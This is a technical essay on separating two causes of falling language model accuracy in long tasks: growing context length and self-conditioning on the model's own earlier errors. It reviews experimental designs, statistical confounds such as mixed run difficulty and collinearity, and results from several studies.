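# Separating the effect of context length from the effect of a language model's own earlier mistakes

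## Two reasons a model gets worse during a long task

People now use large language models for tasks with many steps, such as long conversations, bookkeeping, or programming sessions in which each change builds on the last. Accuracy often falls as the task goes on. A model that almost never fails at the first step may fail noticeably more often at the hundredth, even though the hundredth step is no harder. The two main possible causes are that the text the model has to read keeps getting longer, and that it accumulates the model's own mistakes, which may lead to more mistakes. Both happen during the same run, so it takes care to measure how much each one reduces accuracy.

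Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that shows the problem with few other sources of error. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, every later message names one word, and the model must reply with the total of all the values so far. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Models could look up a value and add two numbers almost perfectly when each step was tested separately. They began to make mistakes when they had to do both and keep the total up to date over many turns (a turn is one message to the model and its reply).

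### Two ways to score a run

Suppose the model answers 67 instead of 57 at "coach", then answers 3 at "doubt". The total is now wrong, but the model did the last step correctly, since 67 − 64 = 3. Whether the third turn counts as a failure depends on whether we score the total or the step.

*Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the update at a given turn is correct, regardless of whether the previous state was correct. The answer 3 counts as a success by this measure. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given step, so this run counts as a failure at "coach" and at every later step.

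The difference matters because task accuracy falls even if the model does not get worse. If turn accuracy is a constant p and turns are independent, the chance of t turns in a row without an error is p^t. In the first experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the best model, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant turn accuracy of about 0.955 would be enough to produce that drop. Sinha and colleagues also observed a fall in turn accuracy itself, which does need a separate explanation.

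### Why length and mistakes grow together

The *context* is all the text a model reads before it produces its next answer, including its own earlier answers. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the input at each turn usually holds the whole previous conversation plus the new message, and that the reply then becomes part of the next turn's input. Anthropic's programming interface stores nothing between requests by default, so Anthropic tells developers to send the full history each time and leave the model's replies unchanged. On recent Claude models, the history by default also includes the reasoning the model wrote before its earlier answers.

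At turn 100 of the running total, the model reads 99 of its own replies. Suppose the opening prompt takes up L tokens, each turn adds c tokens, and the model gets each update wrong with probability q. Before turn t, the context holds L + c(t − 1) tokens and, on average, q(t − 1) faulty updates. Both rise linearly with t, so a graph of accuracy against turn number also shows accuracy against context length and against the average number of past mistakes.

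A *confound* is a second cause that varies together with the one under study and can be mistaken for it. Context length and the model's earlier mistakes are confounds for each other because both grow during the run. If q rises during the run, mistakes accumulate faster than text, but both still grow. Wrong numbers can also spread faster than slips occur. After a single slip at turn 30, the 69 totals from turn 31 to turn 99 will normally all be wrong, even if the model adds every later word correctly.

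Removing the mistakes doesn't separate the two effects either, because it usually changes the context length too. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with neutral text, so it needed an extra condition in which the replacements were as long as the originals.

### Why length could hurt

*Context-length degradation* is a loss of accuracy as the context grows, even when nothing in it is wrong. One reason to expect it comes from the arithmetic of attention, the operation by which most current language models draw on earlier text. For each token it processes, the model computes a score for every token it can attend to. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose one token carries the needed information and its score exceeds the score of every other token by a gap C. Among N tokens, its weight is

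w = e^C / (e^C + N − 1).

With C = 7, a value chosen only for illustration, the weight is about 0.52 among 1,000 tokens, 0.10 among 10,000 and 0.01 among 100,000. The needed token's share shrinks even though it is just as relevant. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more generally that a large enough N overwhelms any fixed gap. C would have to rise roughly with the logarithm of N to hold the weight steady. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among many to this dilution, and one of the corrections it considers multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to log N.

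The formula describes a single attention operation under a simplifying assumption. Real models run many such operations and can learn larger gaps, so the formula can't be used to estimate their accuracy.

Dilution is only one possible cause. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points to training data, where short sequences are typically more common than long ones, so models get less practice at connecting distant pieces of text. It also notes that n tokens form n² pairs, which stretches a model's ability to capture the relations between them. Anthropic expects these factors to cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that performance fell even when the added text was only whitespace, which is evidence that length does some harm by itself.

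The choice of whitespace matters because most added text does more than lengthen the context. By turn 100, the running-total context contains 99 earlier totals in identical format, and only the latest is useful. If the model adds the new value to the total from turn 60, the error comes from the content of the old text, even though that total was correct when the model wrote it. *Distraction* is the loss of accuracy caused by the content of irrelevant text rather than its length. Comparing turn 1 with turn 100 of an error-free history measures the combined effect of distraction and length, unless the experimenter takes further steps to separate them.

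### Why mistakes could lead to more mistakes

*Self-conditioning* is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier mistakes in the context. One reason to expect it is that much of a model's training consists of predicting the next token of existing text, where errors tend to cluster. A page of careless arithmetic, for example, probably continues with more careless arithmetic. A model that has learned this pattern well will assign a higher probability to errors when the context already contains them.

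Code models showed a similar effect early on. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) presented Codex, a GPT model trained further on code from GitHub. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, describes how Codex performed when its prompts contained subtle bugs. Larger versions produced more correct code overall, but the gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts widened with size. The explanation in *Inverse Scaling* is that buggy code in the training data is likely to precede more buggy code, so continuing the bugs may be the better prediction even though the user wants working code.

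Those bugs came with the prompt, whereas self-conditioning concerns mistakes the model made itself. That difference may not protect the model, because its own earlier replies are also text in its context. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link to in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The running-total prompt contains a few worked examples for the model to imitate, but late in the run the model's own replies far outnumber them. If a fair number of those replies are wrong, the same tendency to imitate could make the next answer more likely to be wrong.

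Failed attempts at reasoning problems have a comparable effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and reported performance drops of 10–20% when the context contained failed attempts. The models' new reasoning also tended to repeat the structure of the earlier errors.

A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones even when they aren't wrong. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies this broader influence by placing a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measuring how much this shifts the odds of its answer to a different question. Self-conditioning is a narrower effect, and to show it, an experimenter has to find that wrong earlier answers lower accuracy more than correct ones in the same place.

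### Dividing up the loss

A(t, e) is the turn accuracy at turn t when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. At turn 1 there are no earlier answers, so A(1) has no second argument. A(100, 0) is the turn accuracy at turn 100 when all the earlier answers are correct, and A(100, 0.2) is the turn accuracy at the same turn when a fifth of them are wrong.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that

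- A(1) = 0.98
- A(100, 0) = 0.90
- A(100, 0.2) = 0.80

Someone who watches only the start and the end of an ordinary run sees accuracy go from 98% to 80%, a loss of 18 percentage points. The middle value divides that loss:

A(1) − A(100, 0) = 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08

A(100, 0) − A(100, 0.2) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

Of the 18 points in this example, 8 come with length, including any distraction from correct old totals, and 10 come with mistakes. Attributing all 18 to mistakes would overstate self-conditioning by 80%, and attributing them all to length would overstate the effect of length by 125%.

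The 10-point loss applies only to turn 100 with a fifth of the earlier answers wrong. The loss might be much larger if half of them were wrong, and at turn 20 the same fifth might do less harm or more. Mistakes may also do extra damage because the context is long. The subtraction would then count that extra damage as self-conditioning, since it compares the two histories only at turn 100.

### What depends on the answer

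The two causes need different fixes. Suppose engineers improve the invented model until length no longer hurts its performance, and A(100, 0) rises to 0.98. If mistakes still lower the result by 10 points, A(100, 0.2) rises only to 0.88. A longer usable context doesn't reduce the effect of wrong answers already in the text, and it leaves room for more of them.

The task fits easily within the nominal context window of recent models. A hundred turns of single words and short numbers should need only a few thousand tokens, and Anthropic lists windows of a million for its recent models. Results from Sinha and colleagues suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Very large models that answered without writing out any reasoning stayed near-perfect for 100 turns when the history was corrected, but lost accuracy when it contained errors.

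Forecasts are affected too, in a way that is easy to get wrong. Under the assumption of a constant turn accuracy p, Sinha and colleagues derive the number of turns a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For p = 0.98 and s = 0.5, this gives about 34 turns. Under the formula, H grows faster and faster as p approaches 1, so small gains in p look very valuable. But Sinha and colleagues assume a constant p only to simplify the algebra, and their experiments show turn accuracy falling, so a forecaster has to decide what to use instead of a constant p.

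Self-conditioning doesn't affect the chance of completing a run without a mistake, because until the first mistake the context contains none for the model to continue. The chance of getting through turn t without a mistake is therefore roughly the product A(1) × A(2, 0) × … × A(t, 0). This assumes that a naturally clean history affects the model in the same way as one that an experimenter has corrected. In the invented example, suppose accuracy on a clean history falls evenly from 0.98 at turn 1 to 0.90 at turn 100. If accuracy had stayed at 0.98, 13% of runs would get through all 100 turns without a mistake. The decline with length reduces that to about 0.2%.

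Many real tasks can tolerate some mistakes. A programmer can fix a bug later, and one bad entry in a ledger need not ruin the rest. Success then depends on how many later steps the model gets right after a mistake, so self-conditioning matters a great deal, because each new mistake raises the chance of the next. If context length causes most of the loss in such tasks, better handling of long contexts should improve long runs fairly directly. If the model's own mistakes cause most of it, reliability will depend much more on how rarely the model makes a first mistake and on whether anything stops it from continuing the pattern.

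## Why the log of an ordinary run cannot separate the two causes

The easiest evidence to collect about long tasks comes from logs, the unedited transcripts of ordinary runs. Anyone with a few thousand logs can mark the mistakes and check whether they tend to follow other mistakes. They usually do, but the same pattern can appear when earlier mistakes have no influence on later ones. The success rate can also fall steeply as tasks get longer, even if the model stays as accurate at each step as it was at the start.

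### A steep decline at a constant error rate

If a model has the same 1% chance of error at every step, its probability of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that this probability drops below one half at step 69.

The horizon formula of Sinha and colleagues, H = ln(s) / ln(p), generalises this calculation. Setting p^H, the chance of H correct steps in a row at accuracy p, equal to the success rate s and taking logarithms gives H ln(p) = ln(s). With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is 68.97, so the chance of having made no mistake falls below one half at the 69th step. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), and the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving a small error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

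Sinha and colleagues assume that steps are independent, that accuracy is constant, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. An agent that repairs its mistakes will finish more tasks than their formula, p^H, predicts. Wang and colleagues point out that dependence between steps can also make the chance of a perfect run much higher or lower than p^H.

### Reading the hazard instead

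The *hazard* at step t is the probability of a first error at that step, among runs with no error before it. If λ(t) is the hazard, the share of runs that are still free of mistakes after N steps is

S(N) = (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(N)).

S(N) is the same as task accuracy, and its graph is a survival curve. The curve cannot rise, even if the model becomes more reliable during the run, because no factor in the product exceeds 1.

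In an invented example, model A has a hazard of 1% throughout, while model B has a hazard of 0.5% for the first 50 steps and 1.5% for the next 50. Both get through 100 steps without a mistake in about 37% of runs. Their survival curves differ in the middle (61% for A and 78% for B at step 50), but both slope downwards throughout, so a reader would have to compare the slopes carefully to notice that B's hazard has tripled. A graph of the hazard makes the increase obvious, which is why *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports hazards for a 400-step ledger task.

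The hazard at a step, as estimated from a log, is the number of first errors at that step divided by the number of runs that reached it without an error. Among 1,000 runs of model A, about 10 make their first error at step 1. Roughly 370 reach step 100 without an error, and about 4 of those make their first error there. The count of first errors drops from 10 to 4 even though the hazard is 1% at both steps. Late estimates are also noisy because so few runs remain.

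A rising hazard is evidence that models get worse as runs go on, but it isn't evidence of self-conditioning, because self-conditioning can start only after the first mistake. Looking for self-conditioning in a log requires comparing runs that already contain a mistake with runs that don't, and those runs may have differed from the start.

### Hard runs contain more mistakes

Suppose half of all runs are easy, with a 2% chance of error at each turn, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nothing earlier in a run changes these chances. The log doesn't record which runs are hard, but a run with a mistake in it is more likely to be one of them.

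Take a run with no errors in its first ten turns. An easy run gets that far with probability 0.98^10 = 0.817, a hard run with probability 0.90^10 = 0.349. Since the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(hard | no errors) = 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.817) = 0.30.

The chance of an error at turn 11 is then 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 10%, or about 4.4%.

Now take a run with two errors in its first ten turns. For any particular placement of those errors, the probability is 0.02² × 0.98^8 = 0.00034 in an easy run and 0.10² × 0.90^8 = 0.00430 in a hard one. (The number of possible placements is the same for both, so it cancels.) This gives

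P(hard | two errors) = 0.00430 / (0.00430 + 0.00034) = 0.93,

and the chance of an error at turn 11 is 0.07 × 2% + 0.93 × 10%, or about 9.4%.

| Errors in the first ten turns | Chance that the run is hard | Chance of an error at turn 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 70% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 93% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 99% | 9.9% |

Past errors predict later ones here only because they indicate what kind of run this is, so deleting them from the context would not change the error rate. Even so, the error rate rises steadily with the number of past errors, more than doubling between zero and two, much as it would if earlier mistakes caused later ones.

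Mixed difficulty also distorts the hazard. In this example it starts at 6%, falls to 4.4% after ten turns and keeps falling towards 2%, even though no run has improved, because hard runs make their first mistake sooner and drop out of the calculation. In a real log, the same effect could cancel a real rise caused by longer contexts and leave the hazard looking flat. Mixed difficulty makes the horizon formula inaccurate too. At the average error rate of 6%, the formula predicts that about 5% of runs will pass 50 turns without a mistake, but the true figure is 18%.

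Runs differ even in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues drew new values for the 100 words in each run, so the total may stay near zero in one run and climb into the high hundreds in another. The larger sums may be harder. Agent tasks, in which a model acts through tools over many steps, vary far more.

### What studies of pooled logs can support

Wang and colleagues cite a result from SWE-agent, a system that lets a model edit code. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The earlier failure may have harmed the later attempts, but the code in those places may also have been difficult to edit.

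*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,518 agent runs, reports a much larger jump. For software engineering and computer use, labels marked each step as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The paper describes this as a wrong step making the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

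That is a causal interpretation of figures that pool runs across tasks and models. Suppose 88% of runs had no errors, and each step in the other 12% had an independent 40.4% chance of being wrong. Only the second group contains wrong steps, so the error rate would be 40.4% after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. This mixture reproduces the software engineering result exactly, even though no mistake in it affects a later step. Real runs are less tidy, and errors in agent runs very probably do cause further errors, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much of the jump this effect explains.

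Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones without self-conditioning. An agent that has damaged a file may take further wrong steps because the file is damaged, whether or not it can still read its earlier reasoning. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the mistakes into fresh faults and consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh faults fell from 58% in the first third of the runs to 39% in the last third. This is evidence that errors have lasting consequences, which could reach later steps through the agent's environment as well as through the text in its context.

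*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines how far task difficulty can be mistaken for a warning sign within a run. It scores predictors of failure by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a collection of 80,036 coding runs, one predictor scored 0.945 using only how often the same model had failed at the same task, and nothing from the run itself. Among runs of one model on one task, it scored exactly 0.5 because it gave them all the same risk.

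Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted whether a run would end in failure. After reading the first five turns, their predictor scored 0.686 across all runs but 0.543 when the model and task were the same. After twenty turns, the score for the same model and task was 0.653, so later behaviour did help predict the outcome of a particular run. In another collection, that score stayed at chance throughout the first twenty turns. These results don't measure self-conditioning, because the predictor's target was final failure rather than the next mistake, but they show that a strong association in pooled logs can come almost entirely from differences between tasks.

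Sinha and colleagues supplemented their controlled experiments with an estimate from logs. They read the stated reasons for failure in annotated runs that Zhu and colleagues had released, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run broke down, including cases where an agent misjudged its progress because of its own previous outputs. They estimated that about 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text environment), and 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop). They caution that judging whether a step is correct is subjective in such tasks, which makes a quantitative study difficult.

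The reading covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents repeated a mistake and still succeeded. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it still lacks the fact that would have prevented the first one. The estimate gives a reason to test for self-conditioning in these environments, but it can't show how many of the failures would disappear if the earlier mistakes were removed from the context.

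### Repeating the same task

A better use of logs is to compare several attempts by the same model at the same task. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. In 515 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Lee defined the standard tools for each task as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, and called any use of another tool "off-canonical".

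After one off-canonical call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-canonical, against a baseline rate of 18.1%. The analysis gave each run its own baseline, so an agent that chose unusual tools throughout couldn't produce this result.

Comparisons within a run are biased against Lee's finding because they make an error look less likely after another error than after a correct turn. Suppose a ten-turn run has exactly two errors and earlier turns don't influence later ones. After an error, only one error remains among the other nine turns, so the next turn is wrong with probability 1/9. After a correct turn, the probability is 2/9. The bias shrinks as runs get longer, and it should amount to only a few percentage points in Lee's data, which has more than 20 pairs of calls per run.

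Lee's natural experiment seems too weak to support a causal claim about self-conditioning, although Wang and colleagues accept it, along with experiments on edited histories, as support for causal claims. An off-canonical call isn't necessarily a mistake, since a successful run can use a tool that most others don't. Difficulty can also change during a run. If one part of a task needs the same unusual tool several times, off-canonical calls will cluster there, and a single baseline per run doesn't correct for this. Lee's main result is that successful runs stay closer to the standard tools, and Lee concedes a related problem with it, that some unobserved feature of a run might cause both the tool choices and the success.

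### Late turns, early turns and regression

Comparing the end of a run with its beginning avoids differences between runs, but it again confounds length with mistakes. Mistakes also lengthen agent runs. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Even the direction of the association between length and failure depends on which runs are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent, but often shorter when different agents attempted the same task.

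The usual statistical remedy is regression. If e is the probability of an error at a given turn, an analyst might fit

ln(e / (1 − e)) = a + b × (context length) + c × (number of past errors)

and read c as the strength of self-conditioning. To separate b from c, the data must include long contexts with few errors and short contexts with many. Ordinary runs contain few of either. In runs of 100 turns with a constant error rate of 10%, the correlation between the turn number and the number of past errors is 0.81. At an error rate of 30% it is 0.94. The two predictors are then nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a straight-line function of the other, and small accidents in the data can shift the credit between them. Rarer errors weaken the correlation, but they also leave fewer runs with several mistakes to learn from.

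More data would make the estimates of b and c more precise, but it wouldn't remove the influence of difficulty, which the equation leaves out. Among runs of the same length, some contain more errors through bad luck and some because they are harder. If luck were the only cause, comparing these runs would be as good as an experiment. But in the example with easy and hard runs, difficulty accounts for 23% of the variance in the error count after ten turns and 74% after a hundred. So in long runs, where self-conditioning should have had the most time to build up, the count mainly measures difficulty. An analyst can add the task and the model to the equation, but part of what makes a particular step hard will remain unrecorded.

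An experimenter can break the link by editing the history to set how many mistakes it contains, as Sinha and colleagues did in the running-total task. Suppose a coin toss before turn 11 determines whether a run continues from a history with no errors or from one of the same length with two errors. Both groups will contain easy and hard runs in equal numbers. If past mistakes have no influence, both groups will have an error rate of 6% at turn 11, compared with 4.4% and 9.4% in the log.

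## Measuring what length does when nothing in the context is wrong

An experimenter can vary the length of the context while keeping the number of past mistakes at zero, and so measure A(1) − A(100, 0), the loss of accuracy that occurs without any mistakes. But adding text changes several things at once, and each can lower accuracy.

### Four things that grow together

In the running-total task, every turn adds tokens and another outdated total that the model must distinguish from the latest one. Every turn also puts the dictionary farther from the word the model has to look up. The dictionary always has 100 entries, but in a task such as keeping a ledger, the number of items to track may also grow.

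Each of these needs its own control. The experimenter can add tokens and little else by putting blank text at the start of the prompt, where it doesn't separate facts that the model must combine. To test distance, the experimenter keeps the total length fixed and moves the needed facts. To test competing text, the experimenter replaces blank text with text of the same length that resembles the needed facts. To test the number of items, the experimenter adds items and removes an equal amount of filler.

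*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) shows how, without such controls, an effect of proof depth can be mistaken for an effect of context length. It tests multi-step deduction, and in the first version of the test the context contained only the statements that the proof needed. Longer proofs therefore had longer contexts, with a correlation of 0.97. In a regression, context length accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, and proof depth had no significant effect. When the researchers then gave questions of every depth a context of the same length, accuracy fell as depth increased.

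Accuracy also fell as the context got longer. On the shallowest questions, it fell from 99.1% with a median of 133 tokens to 85.5% with a median of 2,604. The longer contexts contained statements that weren't needed to answer the question, so the 13.6-point loss includes any distraction those statements caused.

Another common flaw is comparing different questions at different lengths, since the questions about longer texts may be harder. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026), a test of memory in models that process speech, avoided this by keeping each question, its answer and the evidence fixed while the conversation history grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each longer history contained all of the shorter one. The added sessions included both unrelated ones and misleading ones on the same topic, so the observed decline combines the effects of length and competing text.

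### Essays, whitespace and masked filler

Du and colleagues went further than most in separating these effects. They split each problem into evidence, which holds all the information needed, and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. Their tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and one of their own, VarSum. In VarSum, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. This task is the closest to the running total, because the model only has to look up numbers and add them. They mainly tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

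To check whether models fail on long texts because they can't find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. On MMLU, Llama recited 97% of the problems exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy at solving them fell from 63.2% without filler to 39.0% with it.

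The check worked less well elsewhere. Llama's exact recitation on VarSum fell by 17 points at 30,000 tokens, and Mistral's on MMLU fell by 29, more than its accuracy did. A successful recitation also shows only that the model can find the evidence when told to copy it, and the model might still overlook some of it while solving the problem.

Du and colleagues then tested four versions of the filler. The first used essays by Paul Graham, and the second replaced them with whitespace. In the third, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. In the fourth, they put whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives the loss in percentage points with 30,000 tokens of filler.

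| Model and task | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
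| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Essays lowered scores more than whitespace did in every row, by 4 to 38 points. That difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the essays distracted the models. Whitespace still lowered scores by 7 to 48 points, even though it contains almost nothing that could distract a model.

### Why masking points to position

Masked filler receives no attention weight and drops out of the softmax sum. The N in the dilution formula counts only the tokens the model can attend to, so it is as small as in the short prompt. Neither dilution nor distraction can explain a loss in this condition, because the model can attend to the same text as in the short prompt.

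The remaining difference is the distance between the evidence and the question, since the masked filler still occupies 30,000 positions between them and models of this kind take into account how far apart two tokens are. Losses of 7.9 to 50 points therefore suggest that the models use the same facts less well when the question is farther away. Du and colleagues link this to a bias that training introduces.

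The exact numbers should be treated with caution. Masking did more harm than whitespace in five of the eight rows, which would be odd if masking only removed sources of harm. Some of the loss may occur because a prompt with a gap of 30,000 positions is very unlike ordinary training text. Du and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. Llama's loss on VarSum with masked filler was 35 points at 7,500 tokens, 24 at 15,000, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000, so single values are clearly noisy. The smallest loss in the masked column, 7.9 points, corresponds to 13 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

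The last column shows results with the extra distance removed and the whitespace still visible to the model. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Distance seems to matter more on some tasks than on others. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced Llama's loss on VarSum from 48 to 20 points, but on MMLU only from 20.2 to 19.4.

This makes the length effect in the running-total task hard to predict from the task's layout. The latest total is always close to the next question, as in the last column, while the dictionary gets farther away at every turn, as in the other three columns.

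### The closed models

Du and colleagues also gave whitespace filler to three closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a version of Claude. Their losses were mostly smaller and varied a lot between tasks. With 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on VarSum. Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. On HumanEval it lost 11.0 points with 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 with 30,000, which doesn't look like a steady effect of length.

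The results for Claude are difficult to use because the rows for VarSum and HumanEval are identical in all four columns (90.2, −0.6, −5.4 and −4.8). At least one row is almost certainly a copying error. HumanEval has 164 problems, and solving 148 of them gives a score of 90.2%, which suggests that the VarSum row is the copy. Still, readers can't rely on either row until the table is corrected. The paper also calls the model Claude-3.5 in the table and Claude-3.7-Sonnet in the text.

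Claude's largest loss, 67.6 points on MMLU, left its accuracy at 14.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Many of its replies were therefore probably refusals or answers in the wrong format. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation check on the closed models because those models sometimes refused to recite, so there is no direct evidence that the closed models could find the text they needed.

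### Reciting the evidence first

If length itself lowers performance, the model should do better when it solves the same problem in a short prompt. Du and colleagues tested this by having the model copy the relevant passages from the long context, then giving it a second prompt that contained only the copied passages and the question.

With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, the method raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy without any filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so shortening the prompt doesn't fully explain the gain. GPT-4o improved by at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a collection of long-context tests.

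The recovery shows that Mistral could extract what it needed from the long text and then use it. It doesn't separate length from distraction, because removing the extra tokens also removes the essays. The method also depends on accurate copying, and Du and colleagues note that a model that copies the wrong passages can do worse than if it had answered directly. Shortening a conversation's history is harder to interpret, because it removes old mistakes along with old text.

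### Earlier work on finding facts and ignoring the rest

Du and colleagues built on several years of research that usually studied one part of the problem at a time. In the standard test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, a model has to find one fact (the "needle") in a long unrelated text. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, review the work that followed. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to neglect information in the middle of a long context. Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant statements could lower accuracy on short reasoning problems. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg examined how input length affects reasoning. RULER added tests with several needles. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the company Chroma, found that distracting text does more damage as the context grows.

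Gao and colleagues fixed the length and varied the share of "hard" passages, which are on the topic of the question but don't contain the answer. At 128,000 tokens, the first few hard passages caused most of the drop in performance. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop occurred when hard passages replaced just the first tenth of the filler.

Their explanation extends the dilution formula by giving each kind of text its own gap C. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, the gap between the needed passage and a repeated filler sentence was 5.83 larger on average than the gap between the needed passage and a hard one. Since e^5.83 is about 340, each hard token receives about 340 times the weight of a filler token. If a tenth of the distracting text is hard, its share of the attention that all the distracting text receives is

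0.1 × 340 / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.97.

Two contexts of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how much their contents compete for attention. A test that pads a conversation with related material will usually give a larger "length" effect than one that pads it with blanks.

Gao and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to isolating length. They started with 131,000 tokens and removed only random Wikipedia passages, so the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. In a second series they removed only hard passages. Accuracy improved about equally in both series as the contexts shrank to 47,000 tokens. If the random passages drew as little attention as the repeated sentence, removing them should hardly have reduced the dilution, so the improvement suggests that something else about length mattered, perhaps distance. However, Gao and colleagues measured the gap for the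 repeated sentence, not for random passages. At 27,000 tokens, accuracy was clearly higher in the series with almost no hard text left than in the one that was almost entirely hard text.

### Tests of models from 2026

Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o are now old, and newer models handle long contexts much better on some tests. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons. It uses BABILong, which takes short puzzles about people moving between rooms and hides their sentences in text from old books. Arjmandi shortened each prompt to 25% of its length in two ways, by cutting out the middle and by removing filler while keeping every puzzle sentence.

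Cutting out the middle of the prompts lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.92 to 0.31. But that cut deleted at least one puzzle sentence in more than 99% of the samples, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length. When the short prompts kept every puzzle sentence, GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 on them and 0.93 on the full prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.73 on both. Two smaller models did better on the short prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from 0.20 to 0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.33 to 0.43.

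Opus's score of 0.73 seems low for a ceiling, which is how Arjmandi interprets it, and his breakdown by task suggests a different explanation. On the puzzles that require two facts, Opus answered 18 of 20 correctly without filler and 7 or 8 with 32,000 tokens, depending on the run. Removing three quarters of the text didn't help (7 of 20), perhaps because most of the loss had already occurred by 8,000 tokens. On the puzzles that require one fact, Opus stayed at 95–100% even with 32,000 tokens.

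This loss doesn't show in the average because the average pools all the puzzles, including a quarter that never had any filler to remove. The samples are small, and the puzzles may differ between the two lengths, but a difference of 50 points or more is too large to put down to chance. Opus also had only 256 output tokens per answer, which left little room for written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 had 2,048.

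Developers mostly report results on MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains several identical requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The table collects figures that R&D World, CodingFleet and All Things How reproduced from the developers' publications. The last row comes from the programmer Simon Willison's blog and is for OpenAI's eight-needle test.

| Model | Score at a shorter length | Score at or near one million tokens |
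|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128,000) | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% (4,000–8,000) | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% (4,000–8,000) | 74.0% |
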